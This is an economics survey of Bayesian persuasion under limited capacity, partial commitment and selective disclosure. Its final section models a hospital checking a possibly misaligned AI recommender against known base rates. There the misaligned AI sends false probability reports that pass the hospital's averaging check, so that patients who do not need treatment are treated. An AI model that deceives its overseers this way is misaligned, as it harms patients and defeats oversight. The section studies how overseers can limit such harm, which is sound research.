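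### Paying for information

Le Treust and Tomala show that a limit on capacity is equivalent to a penalty on information. With the right penalty per bit, the advisor's best payoff is the same whether it faces the limit or loses that amount for every bit beyond the limit. The penalty measures how much one more bit of capacity would be worth, so it is zero if the advisor's ideal signal already fits within the limit.

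In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) assume that the advisor pays for a signal in proportion to how much it would reduce the uncertainty of someone with a fixed reference belief. They use a fixed belief because a drug trial, for example, costs the same however promising the drug looked beforehand. The advisor can still find its best signal by subtracting the cost of reaching each posterior from the value function and then taking the concave closure.

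In their courtroom example, the reference belief is 0.5 and the price is k per unit of entropy, measured with natural logarithms. They report these results:

| price k | judge's two posteriors | conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.15 and 0.5 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.3 only | 0 |

At k = 2, the test the prosecutor would use if evidence were free costs about 0.51 and leaves him with 0.09. A cheaper test leaves him with about 0.26. It still raises the judge's belief in guilt to 0.5 when it points to guilt, because he needs that to win a conviction, but it doesn't prove innocence beyond doubt, which is expensive. The cheaper test carries about 0.1 bits, and a prosecutor who had free evidence but could send only that much information would choose the same test. A high enough price can end persuasion altogether, unlike a capacity limit.

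The judge's payoff is the same whatever the cost of information. In other problems, a higher cost can hurt the decision-maker, and clearly does if the advisor shares her interests. Gentzkow and Kamenica also construct a case in which a higher cost helps her. In their example, the state has two parts, and a small cost leads the advisor to reveal something about the part it would otherwise hide completely.

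### Average constraints compared with limits on each message

A limit on the average number of bits is an ex ante constraint. Doval and Skreta extend Le Treust and Tomala's method to several such constraints at once, with a separate multiplier for each. They show that the advisor needs at most as many messages as there are states plus binding constraints.

The extra message can be necessary. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and a bookmaker earns 1 if a client bets, which she does only when she is certain of the result. With a capacity of half a bit, the bookmaker does best to reveal the result half the time and nothing otherwise. The client's posterior probability of heads is then 0, 0.5 or 1, and no two-message signal does as well. The prosecutor still needs only two messages, because the judge has two actions and merging messages that lead to the same action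 never increases the number of bits sent. Merging can, however, violate other kinds of average constraint.

Babichenko and colleagues compare a limit on the average across messages with the same limit on every message. They find that, for a fixed number of convex constraints and a wide family of payoff functions, the looser average limit improves the advisor's best payoff by at most a constant factor. The prosecutor's payoff can't belong to that family, because a limit of 0.1 bits on every message keeps the judge's belief in guilt below 0.5 and so prevents any conviction, whereas an average limit of 0.1 bits allows a conviction rate of 42%. A regulator who wants to make sure an advisor can never bring about a particular decision therefore has to limit every message.

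A rule could also cap the number of messages. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2020) shows that the best expected payoff for an advisor with k messages is the highest average of at most k points on the value function, weighted so that the beliefs average to the prior. The cap can matter a great deal when there are many states. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2016) proves that even finding a signal within any fixed factor of the best one is NP-hard.

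### What the decision-maker already knows

Capacity and cost limit how much the decision-maker can learn from the advisor. If she has information of her own, she will know at least that much, because the advisor can add to it but can't take it away.

Doval and Skreta consider a judge who has time for only one source, either the prosecutor or a source of her own. The prosecutor's evidence must be at least as useful to her as her own source. If her source would make her verdict right 80 times in 100, the prosecutor can still get all 30 guilty defendants convicted, but only 20 innocent ones. For each further percentage point of accuracy her source offers, he gets one fewer conviction per 100 defendants. Doval and Skreta show that two messages are still enough, although their general bound allows three.

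Now suppose she hears both his evidence and her own source, which is the 80% accurate test from earlier, and the prosecutor can see the test's result. The test gives 38 defendants a 0.63 probability of guilt, and she convicts them without his help. The other 62 have a probability of about 0.1. Six of them are guilty, and he can get her to convict those 6 and 6 innocent ones, which again brings the total to 50. Each posterior from her own source serves as the prior for his evidence, so he can solve a separate persuasion problem for each.

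When the decision depends on the expected value of a number, such as a product's quality, the floor implies that her final posterior means must be at least as spread out as the means she started with. They can also be no more spread out than the true values. (One distribution is more spread out than another here if the second is a mean-preserving contraction of the first.) Sorokin (2026), in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*, asks when the advisor can produce every distribution that satisfies both conditions.

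He assumes that the number has positive density throughout an interval. The two bounds are then exact only if the decision-maker's own information tells her which of several non-overlapping ranges contains the number, and nothing else. A range may be a single point, in which case she knows the number exactly. The problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no question, because the mean determines the whole belief.

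One of his examples shows that both bounds can allow a result that no seller can achieve. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer has seen a label that reads "low" if quality is below 0.4 and "high" if it is above 0.6, with a coin toss deciding in between. Her expected quality is 0.26 after "low" and 0.74 after "high". The bounds allow a seller to move these expectations to 0.25 and 0.75, each half the time, because telling an uninformed buyer which half of the range contains the quality would produce those means, and they are slightly more spread out than 0.26 and 0.74. But a buyer who saw "low" knows that quality is at most 0.6, so nothing can raise her expectation to 0.75. She would always have to end at 0.25, which is impossible because her expectations must average to 0.26. If the label had shown which half contained the quality, the bounds would have been exact.

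A target can be unattainable even when every buyer thinks every quality possible. In another of Sorokin's examples, the target gives everyone whose product is in the middle half of the range a final expectation within 0.0025 of 0.5. Nine buyers in ten can't end there, because what they already know puts the average of those middle qualities too far from 0.5. His proof applies the same idea to targets that pool a short stretch of values and reveal all others. Such a target requires every buyer who may get the pooling message to agree on the average value in that stretch, and buyers can agree on all such stretches only if their information consists of clean ranges. He also shows that any target that satisfies both bounds and is close enough to an unattainable one is unattainable too.

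An advisor with one decision-maker can avoid the difficulty by treating each of the decision-maker's possible starting beliefs separately. This may not work when the payoff depends on how expectations are distributed across a group, as in a second-price auction, where what one bidder learns changes the bids that others face. Sorokin can solve the seller's problem directly when bidders initially know only which range their valuation falls in. With three bidders who know nothing about their own valuations beyond the prior, the seller should reveal the lowest quarter of valuations and pool the rest. If the bidders already know whether their valuation is in the top quarter, the seller should reveal the lowest three-eighths, pool the next three-eighths and give bidders in the top quarter no further information.

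Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, take as given a minimum amount of disclosure, set by law, and a maximum, set by cost or technology. They consider an advisor whose payoff rises ever faster with the expected state up to some point and ever more slowly after it. Without such limits, this advisor reveals low states and pools all states above a cutoff. Augias and Uhe find that a stricter minimum makes the advisor reveal more about states above the cutoff and also raises the cutoff, so the advisor fully reveals more of the low states. Roughly, the advisor pools mediocre states with excellent ones to make the mediocre ones look better, and this works less well once it has to separate some of the excellent ones.

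Sorokin points out that this model fits a law that sets only how informative disclosure must be, because the seller can then plan the required disclosure and its later marketing together. A law that requires disclosure of a particular test result gives buyers a fixed starting point. If the result is a certified energy band, which reports a range, the seller can still achieve exactly the distributions between the two bounds. If it is a noisy score, the seller cannot achieve some of them.

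## What an advisor can achieve without full commitment

All the limits so far apply to an advisor who is bound by the signal it announced. The prosecutor would rather not be bound, because his best test clears four in seven innocent defendants, and each time he loses a conviction he could have had by saying "guilty". If the judge can't check how he arrived at his report, she has no reason to take it at face value.

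*Information Bargaining* (2025) breaks commitment into three steps: the advisor chooses a rule for sending messages, commits to the decision-maker to follow it, and then does so. The decision-maker can interpret a message only if she knows the rule and the advisor follows it. What the advisor can achieve without full commitment depends heavily on which of these conditions fails, and how badly.

### When the advisor can only talk

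Suppose the prosecutor learns the truth and can then send any message without penalty, and nobody can verify it. Economists call this cheap talk. He cares only about the verdict, so if one message gave him a better chance of a conviction than another, he would never send the other, whether the defendant was guilty or innocent. In equilibrium, all the messages he uses must therefore give the same chance of a conviction. But the judge's posterior probabilities of guilt still average to 0.3, so at least one message leaves her probability at 0.3 or below, where she acquits. She must then acquit after all of them, and his conviction rate falls from 60% to 0.

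*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) extends this reasoning to every advisor whose payoff depends only on the action. It proves that the advisor can get a payoff s, at least as good as its payoff from silence, by talking exactly when some signal gives it at least s at every posterior. Without commitment, the advisor's payoff depends on its worst message, because it cannot make up for a bad message with a good one as a committed advisor can.

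Such a signal is enough because the advisor can weaken any message that would give it more than s, which it would otherwise be tempted to send all the time. It makes the message less informative, moving the posterior back towards the prior, until the decision-maker is willing to act in a way that gives the advisor exactly s. She may have to choose at random between two actions to do this. Once every message gives the advisor s, it has no reason to prefer one to another and can stick to its strategy.

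The concave closure can use any straight line between points on the value function's graph, but talk allows only horizontal lines because every message must give the advisor the same payoff. The advisor's best payoff from talk is therefore the value of the quasiconcave envelope at the prior. This envelope is the lowest quasiconcave function that is never below the value function. A function is quasiconcave if its value at any belief between two others is at least the smaller of the values at those two. The prosecutor's value function steps up once and never comes down, so it is already quasiconcave and talk gains him nothing. When there are two states, talk also gains nothing for any advisor who always wants the decision-maker to be more confident of the same one.

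Talk can help when the advisor likes both extremes better than the middle. In Lipnowski and Ravid's main example, a lawmaker can pass reform 1, reform 2 or neither. One reform is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. He passes a reform only if he is at least 3/4 sure that it is good. A think tank gets 1 if he passes reform 1, 2 if he passes reform 2 and 0 if he passes neither. Telling the truth would give it at least 1 in either state, so it can get 1 by talking. It recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it isn't. The lawmaker is then exactly 3/4 sure of reform 2 when he hears it recommended, and he passes it half the time. Each recommendation therefore gives the think tank 1 on average. With commitment, the same recommendations would give it 5/3, because he would pass reform 2 every time it was recommended.

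Lipnowski and Ravid also consider a broker who earns a fee on every trade. She can credibly tell an investor whether his ideal holding is above or below the median, because she profits equally whether he buys or sells. But in problems with finitely many states and actions, they find that for all priors except a set of measure zero, commitment would get the advisor strictly more than talk alone, unless talk already gets it the best payoff it could have at any belief. Corrao (2024) proves that, when the advisor's payoff doesn't depend on the state, a neutral mediator can get the advisor the commitment payoff only if talk alone already does.

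### A rule that the advisor follows only some of the time

Many advisors can commit only partially. A central bank, for example, might publish its methods and follow them except when the government interferes. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, describe such an advisor by its credibility χ, the probability that the message comes from the announced rule. When it doesn't, the advisor sees the state and chooses the message freely. The decision-maker knows χ but can't tell whether the message she received came from the rule.

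The following calculation puts the prosecutor in this model. When he interferes, he always reports "guilty", so at least a share 1 − χ of innocent defendants draw that report. If the announced test flags a share y of innocent defendants, the judge convicts after "guilty" only if

χy + (1 − χ) ≤ 3/7.

With full credibility, the prosecutor's best y is 3/7. At χ = 0.8, he has to announce a stricter test, with y = 2/7, and his interference brings the total share of innocent defendants reported guilty back up to 3/7. At χ = 4/7, the announced test must be perfect, so he in effect reports the truth with probability 4/7 and otherwise says "guilty" regardless of the facts. The judge convicts 60 defendants in 100 in all three cases.

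When χ is below 4/7, he gets no convictions. At χ = 0.5, for instance, even with a perfect announced test, 35 of the 65 defendants who draw "guilty" are innocent, so the judge's belief in guilt is 0.46 and she acquits. Spreading his interference over several messages doesn't help. Together they would still cover more innocent defendants than guilty ones, so at least one would leave her belief below 0.5 and lead to acquittal. When he interferes, he sends only the messages with the best chance of conviction, so if one of them leads to acquittal, they all do.

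The theorem that Lipnowski and colleagues prove for the general model gives the same answer. It separates the messages that pay the advisor most, which are the only ones it sends when it interferes, from the rest, which only the announced rule produces. Let γ be the decision-maker's average belief after the best-paying messages, β her average belief after the others, and k the probability of the others. The advisor's best payoff is the maximum of

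k v̂(β) + (1 − k) v̄(γ).

Here v̄ is the quasiconcave envelope, and v̂ is the concave closure of the value function after capping it at v̄(γ). The cap is needed because an interfering advisor would switch to any message that paid more. The choice of β, γ and k must satisfy Bayes plausibility, kβ + (1 − k)γ = μ₀, and for every state ω

(1 − k)γ(ω) ≥ (1 − χ)μ₀(ω),

so that the best-paying messages have room for all the interference. For the prosecutor, β = 0, γ = 0.5 and k = 0.4 give a payoff of 0.6. The constraint for innocent defendants is 0.6 × 0.5 ≥ 0.7(1 − χ), which holds exactly when χ is at least 4/7. Below that, no γ of 0.5 or more meets both constraints, and any lower γ pays nothing.

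The credibility he needs rises with the judge's threshold. For a threshold t above the prior p, the same steps give χ ≥ (t − p)/(t(1 − p)). With a prior of 0.3:

| judge's threshold | highest conviction rate | lowest credibility that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 33% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 30% | 1 |

In the last row, the judge demands certainty, so the slightest chance of interference stops her from ever convicting. Lipnowski and colleagues show that such a collapse near full credibility is rare. A tiny loss of credibility can substantially reduce the advisor's payoff only if some state is incompatible with the advisor's best outcome, as innocence is here. Sudden collapses at lower levels of credibility, like the one at 4/7, are common. One occurs at some prior and some level of credibility unless full disclosure always gives the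 advisor its best outcome.

The theorem also allows credibility to vary with the state. The prosecutor's credibility matters only when the defendant is innocent, because he would report "guilty" for a guilty defendant whether or not he was bound by his commitment.

A less credible prosecutor announces a stricter test, but the judge gains nothing from it. His interference cancels all the extra accuracy, and her verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100 at every χ. Other decision-makers can gain. In Lipnowski and colleagues' central bank example, a firm makes a large investment if it is at least 3/4 sure that the economy is good, none if it is at least 3/4 sure that the economy is bad, and a small one otherwise. The prior probability of a good economy is 1/2, and the country's leader values a large investment at 2 and a small one at 1.

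| credibility | report that the leader commissions | average investment | firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves the firm's belief to 1/4 or 3/4 | 1.5 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | reveals the state fully | 1.33 | 1/3 |
| below 2/3 | none that helps | 1 | 1/4 |

With a fully credible report, the firm never learns for certain that the economy is bad, so it always invests something. At a credibility of 2/3, the leader has to admit bad news for the firm to believe good news, and the firm avoids some losses as a result. In the prosecutor's case, anyone his best test clears is already certain to be innocent, so he has no further bad news to reveal.

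### When the decision-maker can count the messages

A decision-maker may be unable to see how an advisor chooses each message but know how often it sends each one. Universities publish their grade distributions, for example, and an investor can count how many bonds an agency gives its top rating. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) let the advisor depart from its announced signal in any way that leaves the frequency of every message unchanged. They call a signal credible if no such departure would benefit the advisor, given how the decision-maker responds to the messages.

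The prosecutor's best test is credible in this sense. If he has to report "guilty" for 60 of every 100 defendants, he gets 60 convictions whichever defendants he names, so he gains nothing by departing from the test. Lin and Liu prove that every signal is credible when the advisor's payoff depends only on the action. Holding the prosecutor to a published frequency is therefore enough to raise his conviction rate from 0 under cheap talk to 60%.

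A small change in his preferences could overturn that result, because he is indifferent about whom he names. If he valued convicting a guilty defendant at 1 and an innocent one at 0.9, he would lose 0.1 each time he named an innocent defendant in place of a guilty one, so he would strictly prefer to follow the test. If the two values were reversed, he would gain 0.1 from each such swap. He would then report "guilty" for as many innocent defendants as he could, and the judge would ignore his reports.

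Lin and Liu's own examples use the same prior of 0.3 and threshold of 0.5, but replace the guilty defendant with a good car or an able student.

| advisor's payoff | good case, action taken | good case, not taken | bad case, action taken | bad case, not taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used-car dealer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| school placing students | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With commitment, the school and the dealer would each pass all the good cases and 3/7 of the bad ones. But the dealer could instead fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. The pass rate would stay at 60%, and her total payoff per 100 cars would rise from 120 to 150 if buyers kept trusting the label, but they won't. No other informative signal would work either, because if one message led to a sale and another didn't, she would gain 1 by swapping a good car under the first for a bad car under the second. She therefore sells nothing.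 The school would lose 1 from each such swap, so it has no reason to make one and keeps its full commitment payoff.

How much an advisor can achieve with credible signals depends on when each side gains most from the action. The dealer gains more from selling a bad car than a good one, while the buyer gains more from buying a good one. Lin and Liu prove that no credible signal can change what the decision-maker does when the two sides' gains run in opposite directions like this. If the gains run in the same direction and there are only two actions, the advisor can do as well with credible signals as with full commitment.

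With more actions, the advisor can lose the benefit of commitment even if the gains run in the same direction. Lin and Liu give an example with two states and four actions in which commitment would help the advisor but no credible signal does. To gain, the advisor would have to induce two different middle actions, each at a belief that leaves both states possible. It could then profit by swapping cases between the two messages, so the signal would not be credible.

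The general test for credibility, called cyclical monotonicity, covers swaps among any number of cases. For any list of state-action pairs (ω₁, a₁), …, (ωₙ, aₙ) that occur under the signal, passing each action along to the previous state in the list must not raise the advisor's total payoff:

Σ w(aᵢ, ωᵢ) ≥ Σ w(aᵢ₊₁, ωᵢ), where aₙ₊₁ means a₁.

All this assumes a large number of cases, because a single report on a single case gives the decision-maker no message frequencies to check. Lin and Liu show that their results hold approximately for a large finite sample in which the advisor must send each message a fixed number of times.

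### Private experiments and selective disclosure

An advisor can also undermine its own signal without lying, by gathering more evidence and showing only what helps. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) motivate *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* with the example of drug companies, which register some trials in advance but also run others after approval and sometimes conceal the results. They cite a count of 4,209 trials that were legally due to report results in 2018 and 2019, about 41% of which met the one-year deadline.

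In their model, the advisor commits to a first experiment, whose result is public. It may then run more experiments in private, up to a maximum that only it knows, and disclose whichever results it likes, but it can't fake results. The advisor cares only about the decision-maker's action.

If the decision-maker knows how many extra experiments the advisor can run, those experiments do not hurt the advisor. For example, an advisor that can run exactly three more can run three uninformative ones and disclose all the results, which proves that it is hiding nothing. It then gets its full commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

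If the decision-maker is unsure of the maximum number of tests the advisor can run, the outcome depends on the posteriors that the advisor's best signal produces. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible, in a different sense from Lin and Liu's, if the advisor couldn't gain by proving any state that the belief leaves possible. Both of the prosecutor's posteriors are credible in this sense, because at 0.5 the judge already convicts, and at 0 she knows that the defendant is innocent. So some equilibrium still gives him a 60% conviction rate, however unsure she is about how many tests he can run.

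The earlier judge with two sentences is harder to persuade. She gives a light sentence if her belief in guilt is at least 0.4 and a heavy one if it is at least 0.8, and these are worth 0.6 and 1 to the prosecutor. With a prior of 0.3 and full commitment, the prosecutor does best by leading her to a belief of either 0 or 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.45. Without full commitment, the belief of 0.4 is not credible, because proof of guilt would turn the light sentence into a heavy one. A prosecutor who could run another test would look for that proof and show it only if he found it. When he shows nothing, the judge suspects that he looked and failed, and her belief drops below 0.4.

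Dai and colleagues derive a formula for a family of three-action problems that includes this one, in which the advisor can run either one private experiment or none. It gives the following payoffs:

| probability that he can run a private test | his highest equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.45 |

The advisor does worst when the decision-maker is unsure whether he has a spare test, and loses nothing when she is certain that he has one. The general results are similar. When the advisor prefers higher actions and higher states favour them, a non-credible posterior means that, for some beliefs the decision-maker may hold about the maximum, no equilibrium gives him the commitment payoff. If she is nearly certain of the maximum, some equilibrium gives him close to that payoff.

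Selective disclosure harms the advisor less than interference with the messages themselves, because the advisor can always reveal the state fully in its first experiment. The original prosecutor can therefore always achieve a conviction rate of at least 30%, but he may get no more than that. If the judge gives some probability to infinitely many possible maximums, there is also an equilibrium in which she treats any remaining doubt as proof of innocence, and he can do no better than full disclosure.

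*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* reached a more optimistic conclusion about what an advisor can achieve with private evidence. Dai and colleagues trace the difference to how the decision-maker may react to evidence she didn't expect. The earlier paper's main result allows her to disbelieve even conclusive proof, which deters the advisor from looking for it. Dai and colleagues require her to rule out whatever the evidence rules out, which seems the more reasonable assumption for a rational judge. The earlier paper also constructs equilibria in which her beliefs are consistent with the evidence. In these, she responds to an unexpected disclosure with an action that the advisor dislikes but that is optimal under some belief the evidence allows. The judge who chooses between two sentences has no such action after proof of guilt, because only the heavy sentence is then optimal.

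### Deployed systems

When the advisor is a deployed software system, installing a fixed rule does not guarantee commitment. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* distinguishes two ways commitment can fail: the decision-maker may be unable to see the policy, and the announced or installed policy may be only imperfectly enforceable. A system that applies one fixed rule to millions of users resembles the school with a grading policy, except that employers know the school's policy and users may be unable to inspect the system's code.

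The economic models suggest some partial substitutes for full commitment. If the operator sometimes overrides the system, users can still rely on its messages if they know this happens rarely enough, as the judge can when χ is at least 4/7. If users can't see the rule but can count its outputs, Lin and Liu's test applies, and an AI system held to known frequencies could be as persuasive as one with full commitment. This would fail if the system gained most from a user's action in the cases where the user gained least. Reputation is another possible substitute, and Kamenica cites work by James Best and Daniel Quigley on when a long-lived advisor facing a series of short-lived decision-makers can build enough of a reputation to use any signal it likes.

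## An AI recommender whose reports must match known base rates

A decision-maker that can't inspect an AI system's rule or count its past messages may still know one relevant fact from another source. A hospital, for example, may know what share of its patients need a treatment without knowing which ones. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a decision-maker in this position who considers delegating to an AI system that may be working against it. In the first version of the model, from September 2025, the hospital checks the AI's reports against the known share. The AI can lie, but the probabilities it reports must average to that share. Bayes plausibility places the same requirement on beliefs formed by Bayes' rule, but the requirement protects the decision-maker much less when it applies to an advisor's claims.

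### The report and the check

A share p of the patients needs the treatment. The hospital gains 1 from treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 from treating one who doesn't, and gets 0 from leaving a patient untreated. Its action threshold is therefore a 1/2 probability that the patient needs treatment. If it knows only p, and p is below 1/2, it treats nobody.

The hospital can also give the AI an attribute of each patient, such as a genetic marker or a feature of a scan. It knows how many patients have each value of the attribute, but not how the attribute is related to need. The AI does know. They proceed as follows:

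1. The hospital chooses the attribute.
2. For each value of the attribute, the AI reports a probability that patients with that value need treatment.
3. The hospital checks that these probabilities, weighted by the number of patients with each value, average to p.
4. It treats every patient whose reported probability is at least 1/2.

The AI is either aligned and aims to maximize the hospital's payoff, or misaligned and aims to minimize it. The hospital has to choose the attribute without knowing whether the AI is aligned.

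The judge in the courtroom computed her own posteriors from a test whose error rates she knew, so she could rely on them. The hospital gets its probabilities from the AI and can check only their average. (The false reports that pass this check are the same departures that Lin and Liu's decision-maker cannot detect.)

If p is 0.3, the AI can report a probability of 1/2 or more for at most 60% of patients, by the same ceiling of p/t that limited the prosecutor. But half of the people he got convicted were guilty, whereas the patients treated because of the AI's reports may all be people who don't need the treatment. A misaligned AI can therefore leave the hospital far worse off than if it had received no advice, while the judge was no worse off for hearing the prosecutor.

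### A false report that passes

Suppose p is 0.4 and the attribute identifies need perfectly. It then divides the patients into the 40% who need treatment and the 60% who do not.

| | true probability of need | honest report | false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| smaller group (40% of patients) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| larger group (60% of patients) | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After the honest report, the hospital treats exactly the patients who need it, for a payoff of 0.4 per patient. After the false report, it treats only the 60% who don't need it, for a payoff of −0.6. Both reports average 0.4, which matches the base rate, so both pass the check.

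This reversal works only if need is common enough. To get the larger group treated, the AI must report a probability of at least 1/2 for a share 1 − p of the patients. Even if it reports 0 for everyone else, its average report is then at least (1 − p)/2. That average must equal p, so p must be at least 1/3. If p is 0.3, the larger group contains 70% of patients, and the highest probability the AI can report for them is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the hospital won't treat them.

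The AI can still do harm when p is below 1/3, because the attribute may not work as the hospital hopes. If nobody in the group of 30% needs treatment, the AI can report that all of them do, and the hospital's payoff is −0.3. When p is above 2/3, the reversal fails because the hospital would treat everyone by default and the AI can't make enough patients look healthy.

### The best case and the worst case

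In the best case, the AI is aligned and the attribute is as useful as possible. In the worst case, the AI is misaligned and the attribute is related to need in whatever way makes the AI's lies most harmful. The true probabilities must also average to p, which limits the harm somewhat.

The hospital loses nothing by choosing an attribute with only two values. Suppose p is 0.3 and an attribute sorts 100 patients into ten groups of ten. At best, the hospital treats exactly the 30 patients who need it. But a misaligned AI can report a probability of 1/2 for any six groups and 0 for the other four, and get 60 patients treated who don't need it. If the hospital merges the groups into one of 30 patients and one of 70, the best case is the same, but the AI can get at most 30 patients treated who don't need it.

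So the hospital mainly has to decide how many patients the attribute should isolate from the rest. With p at 0.4, its payoffs per 100 patients are:

| patients in the isolated group | best case | worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −10 |
| 19 | 19 | −19 |
| 20 | 20 | −40 |
| 30 | 30 | −50 |
| 40 | 40 | −60 |
| 50 | 30 | −50 |

As long as the isolated group has fewer than 20 patients, a misaligned AI can get only that group treated. At 20, it can report a probability of exactly 1/2 for the other 80 patients and 0 for the isolated group, which averages to 0.4. The hospital then treats the 80. Only 60 patients don't need treatment, so at least 20 of the 80 do, and the worst payoff is 20 − 60 = −40. With 19 patients isolated, the same report would require 40.5 of the other 81 to need treatment, and the hospital knows that only 40 patients do.

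Three choices matter most. Each gives a pair of payoffs per patient, with the worst case first:

- At the trust point, (−3/5, 2/5), the hospital isolates 40% of patients, enough for an aligned AI to find everyone who needs treatment.
- At the hedge point, (−1/5, 1/5), it isolates just under 20%. It can get as close to this pair as it likes but can't reach it exactly, because at 20% the reversal becomes possible.
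- At the distrust point, (0, 0), it gives the AI nothing to work with and treats nobody.

The hospital can also choose between attributes at random, which gives it any pair on a straight line between two of these points. Isolating 30 patients, for example, is worse than tossing a coin between the hedge and trust points. The coin toss has the same average best case, 30 per 100 patients, but its worst case averages −40 instead of −50. The pairs worth considering therefore lie on two lines, one from distrust to hedge and one from hedge to trust. Each unit gained in the best case lowers the worst case by one unit on the first line and by two on the second.

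Which point the hospital should choose depends on how cautious it is. Let λ be the weight it puts on the worst case, so that it maximises

λ × (worst-case payoff) + (1 − λ) × (best-case payoff).

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this rule in 1951. One can read λ as the probability that the AI is misaligned, if one also assumes that the attribute's true relation to need will suit whichever kind of AI the hospital has. At p = 0.4, the trust point is worth 0.4 − λ, the hedge point 0.2 − 0.4λ and the distrust point 0. The hospital should therefore trust the AI when λ is below 1/3, hedge between 1/3 and 1/2, and shut the AI out above 1/2.

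### Rare groups

When p is below 1/3, the AI can't reverse the attribute, and there is no need for a hedge point. The trade-off is a single line from (0, 0) to (−p, p), and the size of the isolated group caps both the benefit and the harm. If 30% of a hospital's patients need treatment and the hospital will accept wrongly treating at most 10%, it should choose an attribute that singles out no more than 10% of patients. These patients can form one group or several smaller ones. The AI can't get the remaining 90% treated, because it would have to claim that at least 45% of all patients need treatment.

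Common attributes are much riskier. Suppose, again with p at 0.3, that the hospital gives the AI an attribute that splits the patients in half. In the best case, one half contains all 30 patients who need treatment, and the hospital treats that half for a payoff of 30 − 20 = 10 per 100 patients. In the worst case, it treats 50 patients who don't need treatment, for a loss of 50. With an attribute that isolates 10% of patients, the best case is also a payoff of 10, but the worst case is a loss of only 10.

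### Withdrawing trust from one subgroup at a time

A hospital usually knows more than the overall rate. For each combination of age and frequency of episodes, it might know how often patients need an ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to correct an irregular heartbeat. It can then solve the problem separately for each subgroup, using that subgroup's own p.

In subgroups where p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, the hospital trusts the AI until λ reaches 1/2. Hedging matters only when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. For example, if 65% of patients in one subgroup and 52% in another need the procedure, the hospital would treat everyone in both by default, so the AI can change decisions only by getting some patients left out. By hedging, the hospital limits the AI to changing the decision for just under 30% of patients in the first subgroup and just under 4% in the second.

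| share who need treatment | best-case payoff given up by hedging | worst-case payoff saved by hedging | hedge once λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Hedging loses little in the first subgroup, because an aligned AI would change the decision for only 35% of it anyway. In the second, an aligned AI would change the decision for 48%, so a limit of 4% removes nearly all of its usefulness. Among subgroups with need between 1/3 and 2/3, the hospital therefore hedges first in those furthest from 1/2 as λ rises. When λ passes 1/2, the hospital stops using the AI in every subgroup at once, because each remaining unit of possible gain now comes with an equal possible loss.

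### Bounds on the probabilities

So far, a value of the attribute could prove that a patient does or doesn't need treatment. The hospital may know that an attribute is less informative. Let l and h be the lowest and highest probabilities of need that any value can indicate. The true probabilities lie within these bounds, and the hospital rejects any report containing a probability outside them. These are the posterior bounds from before, but they now restrict the AI's reports as well as the true probabilities.

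If p and h are both below 1/2, no report that the hospital would accept can lead it to treat anyone. For instance, a hospital might be sure that nothing in a patient's social media posts could raise the probability that the patient needs treatment from 0.3 to more than 0.45. An AI that had only those posts would have no influence on the hospital's decision and would also be useless to it.

When h is above 1/2 and l is below it, the AI has some influence. Suppose the isolated group is small enough that the AI can't get everyone else treated. In the best case, a share h of the treated patients need treatment, so each one is worth 2h − 1 on average. In the worst case, only a share l do, so each one costs 1 − 2l. Every unit of possible loss then buys

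(2h − 1) / (1 − 2l)

units of possible gain. If an aligned AI is to do as much good as it can, the isolated group should be the largest that could have probability h while everyone else has probability l, which is a share (p − l)/(h − l) of the patients. With p at 0.3, the payoffs per 100 patients are:

| l | h | patients treated | best case | worst case | gain per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
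| 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 | −30 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 25 | 20 | −20 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | −7.5 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 37.5 | 22.5 | −37.5 | 0.6 |

Tightening both bounds equally lowers the stakes but leaves the exchange rate at one for one. Raising only the lower bound improves the rate, and lowering only the upper bound worsens it.

A higher lower bound can also prevent the reversal. Suppose p is again 0.4, l is 0.2 and h is 1. The hospital isolates a quarter of the patients. To get the other three quarters treated, the AI would have to report at least 1/2 for them. To match the base rate, it would then have to report at most 0.1 for the isolated quarter. That is below the lower bound, so the hospital would reject the report.

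### Why the evidence should be one-sided

When most patients don't need treatment, the hospital should want evidence that can prove patients need it but can't prove that they don't. Raising h helps whether the AI is aligned or misaligned. An aligned AI can then identify patients who certainly need treatment, and because this group is smaller, a misaligned AI gets fewer people treated. So h should be 1 whatever the value of λ.

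Lowering l can help both an aligned AI and a misaligned one. The hospital leaves patients untreated by default, so it doesn't need proof that they are healthy. But such proof helps an aligned AI separate healthy patients from those in need, so that fewer patients in need go untreated. A misaligned AI can use the same evidence to find patients who certainly don't need treatment and recommend them for it. If no evidence could put anyone's probability of need below 0.2, at least a fifth of the patients a misaligned AI got treated would benefit.

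A higher lower bound hurt the prosecutor too, but here the decision-maker chooses it, as protection against an advisor that may be hostile.

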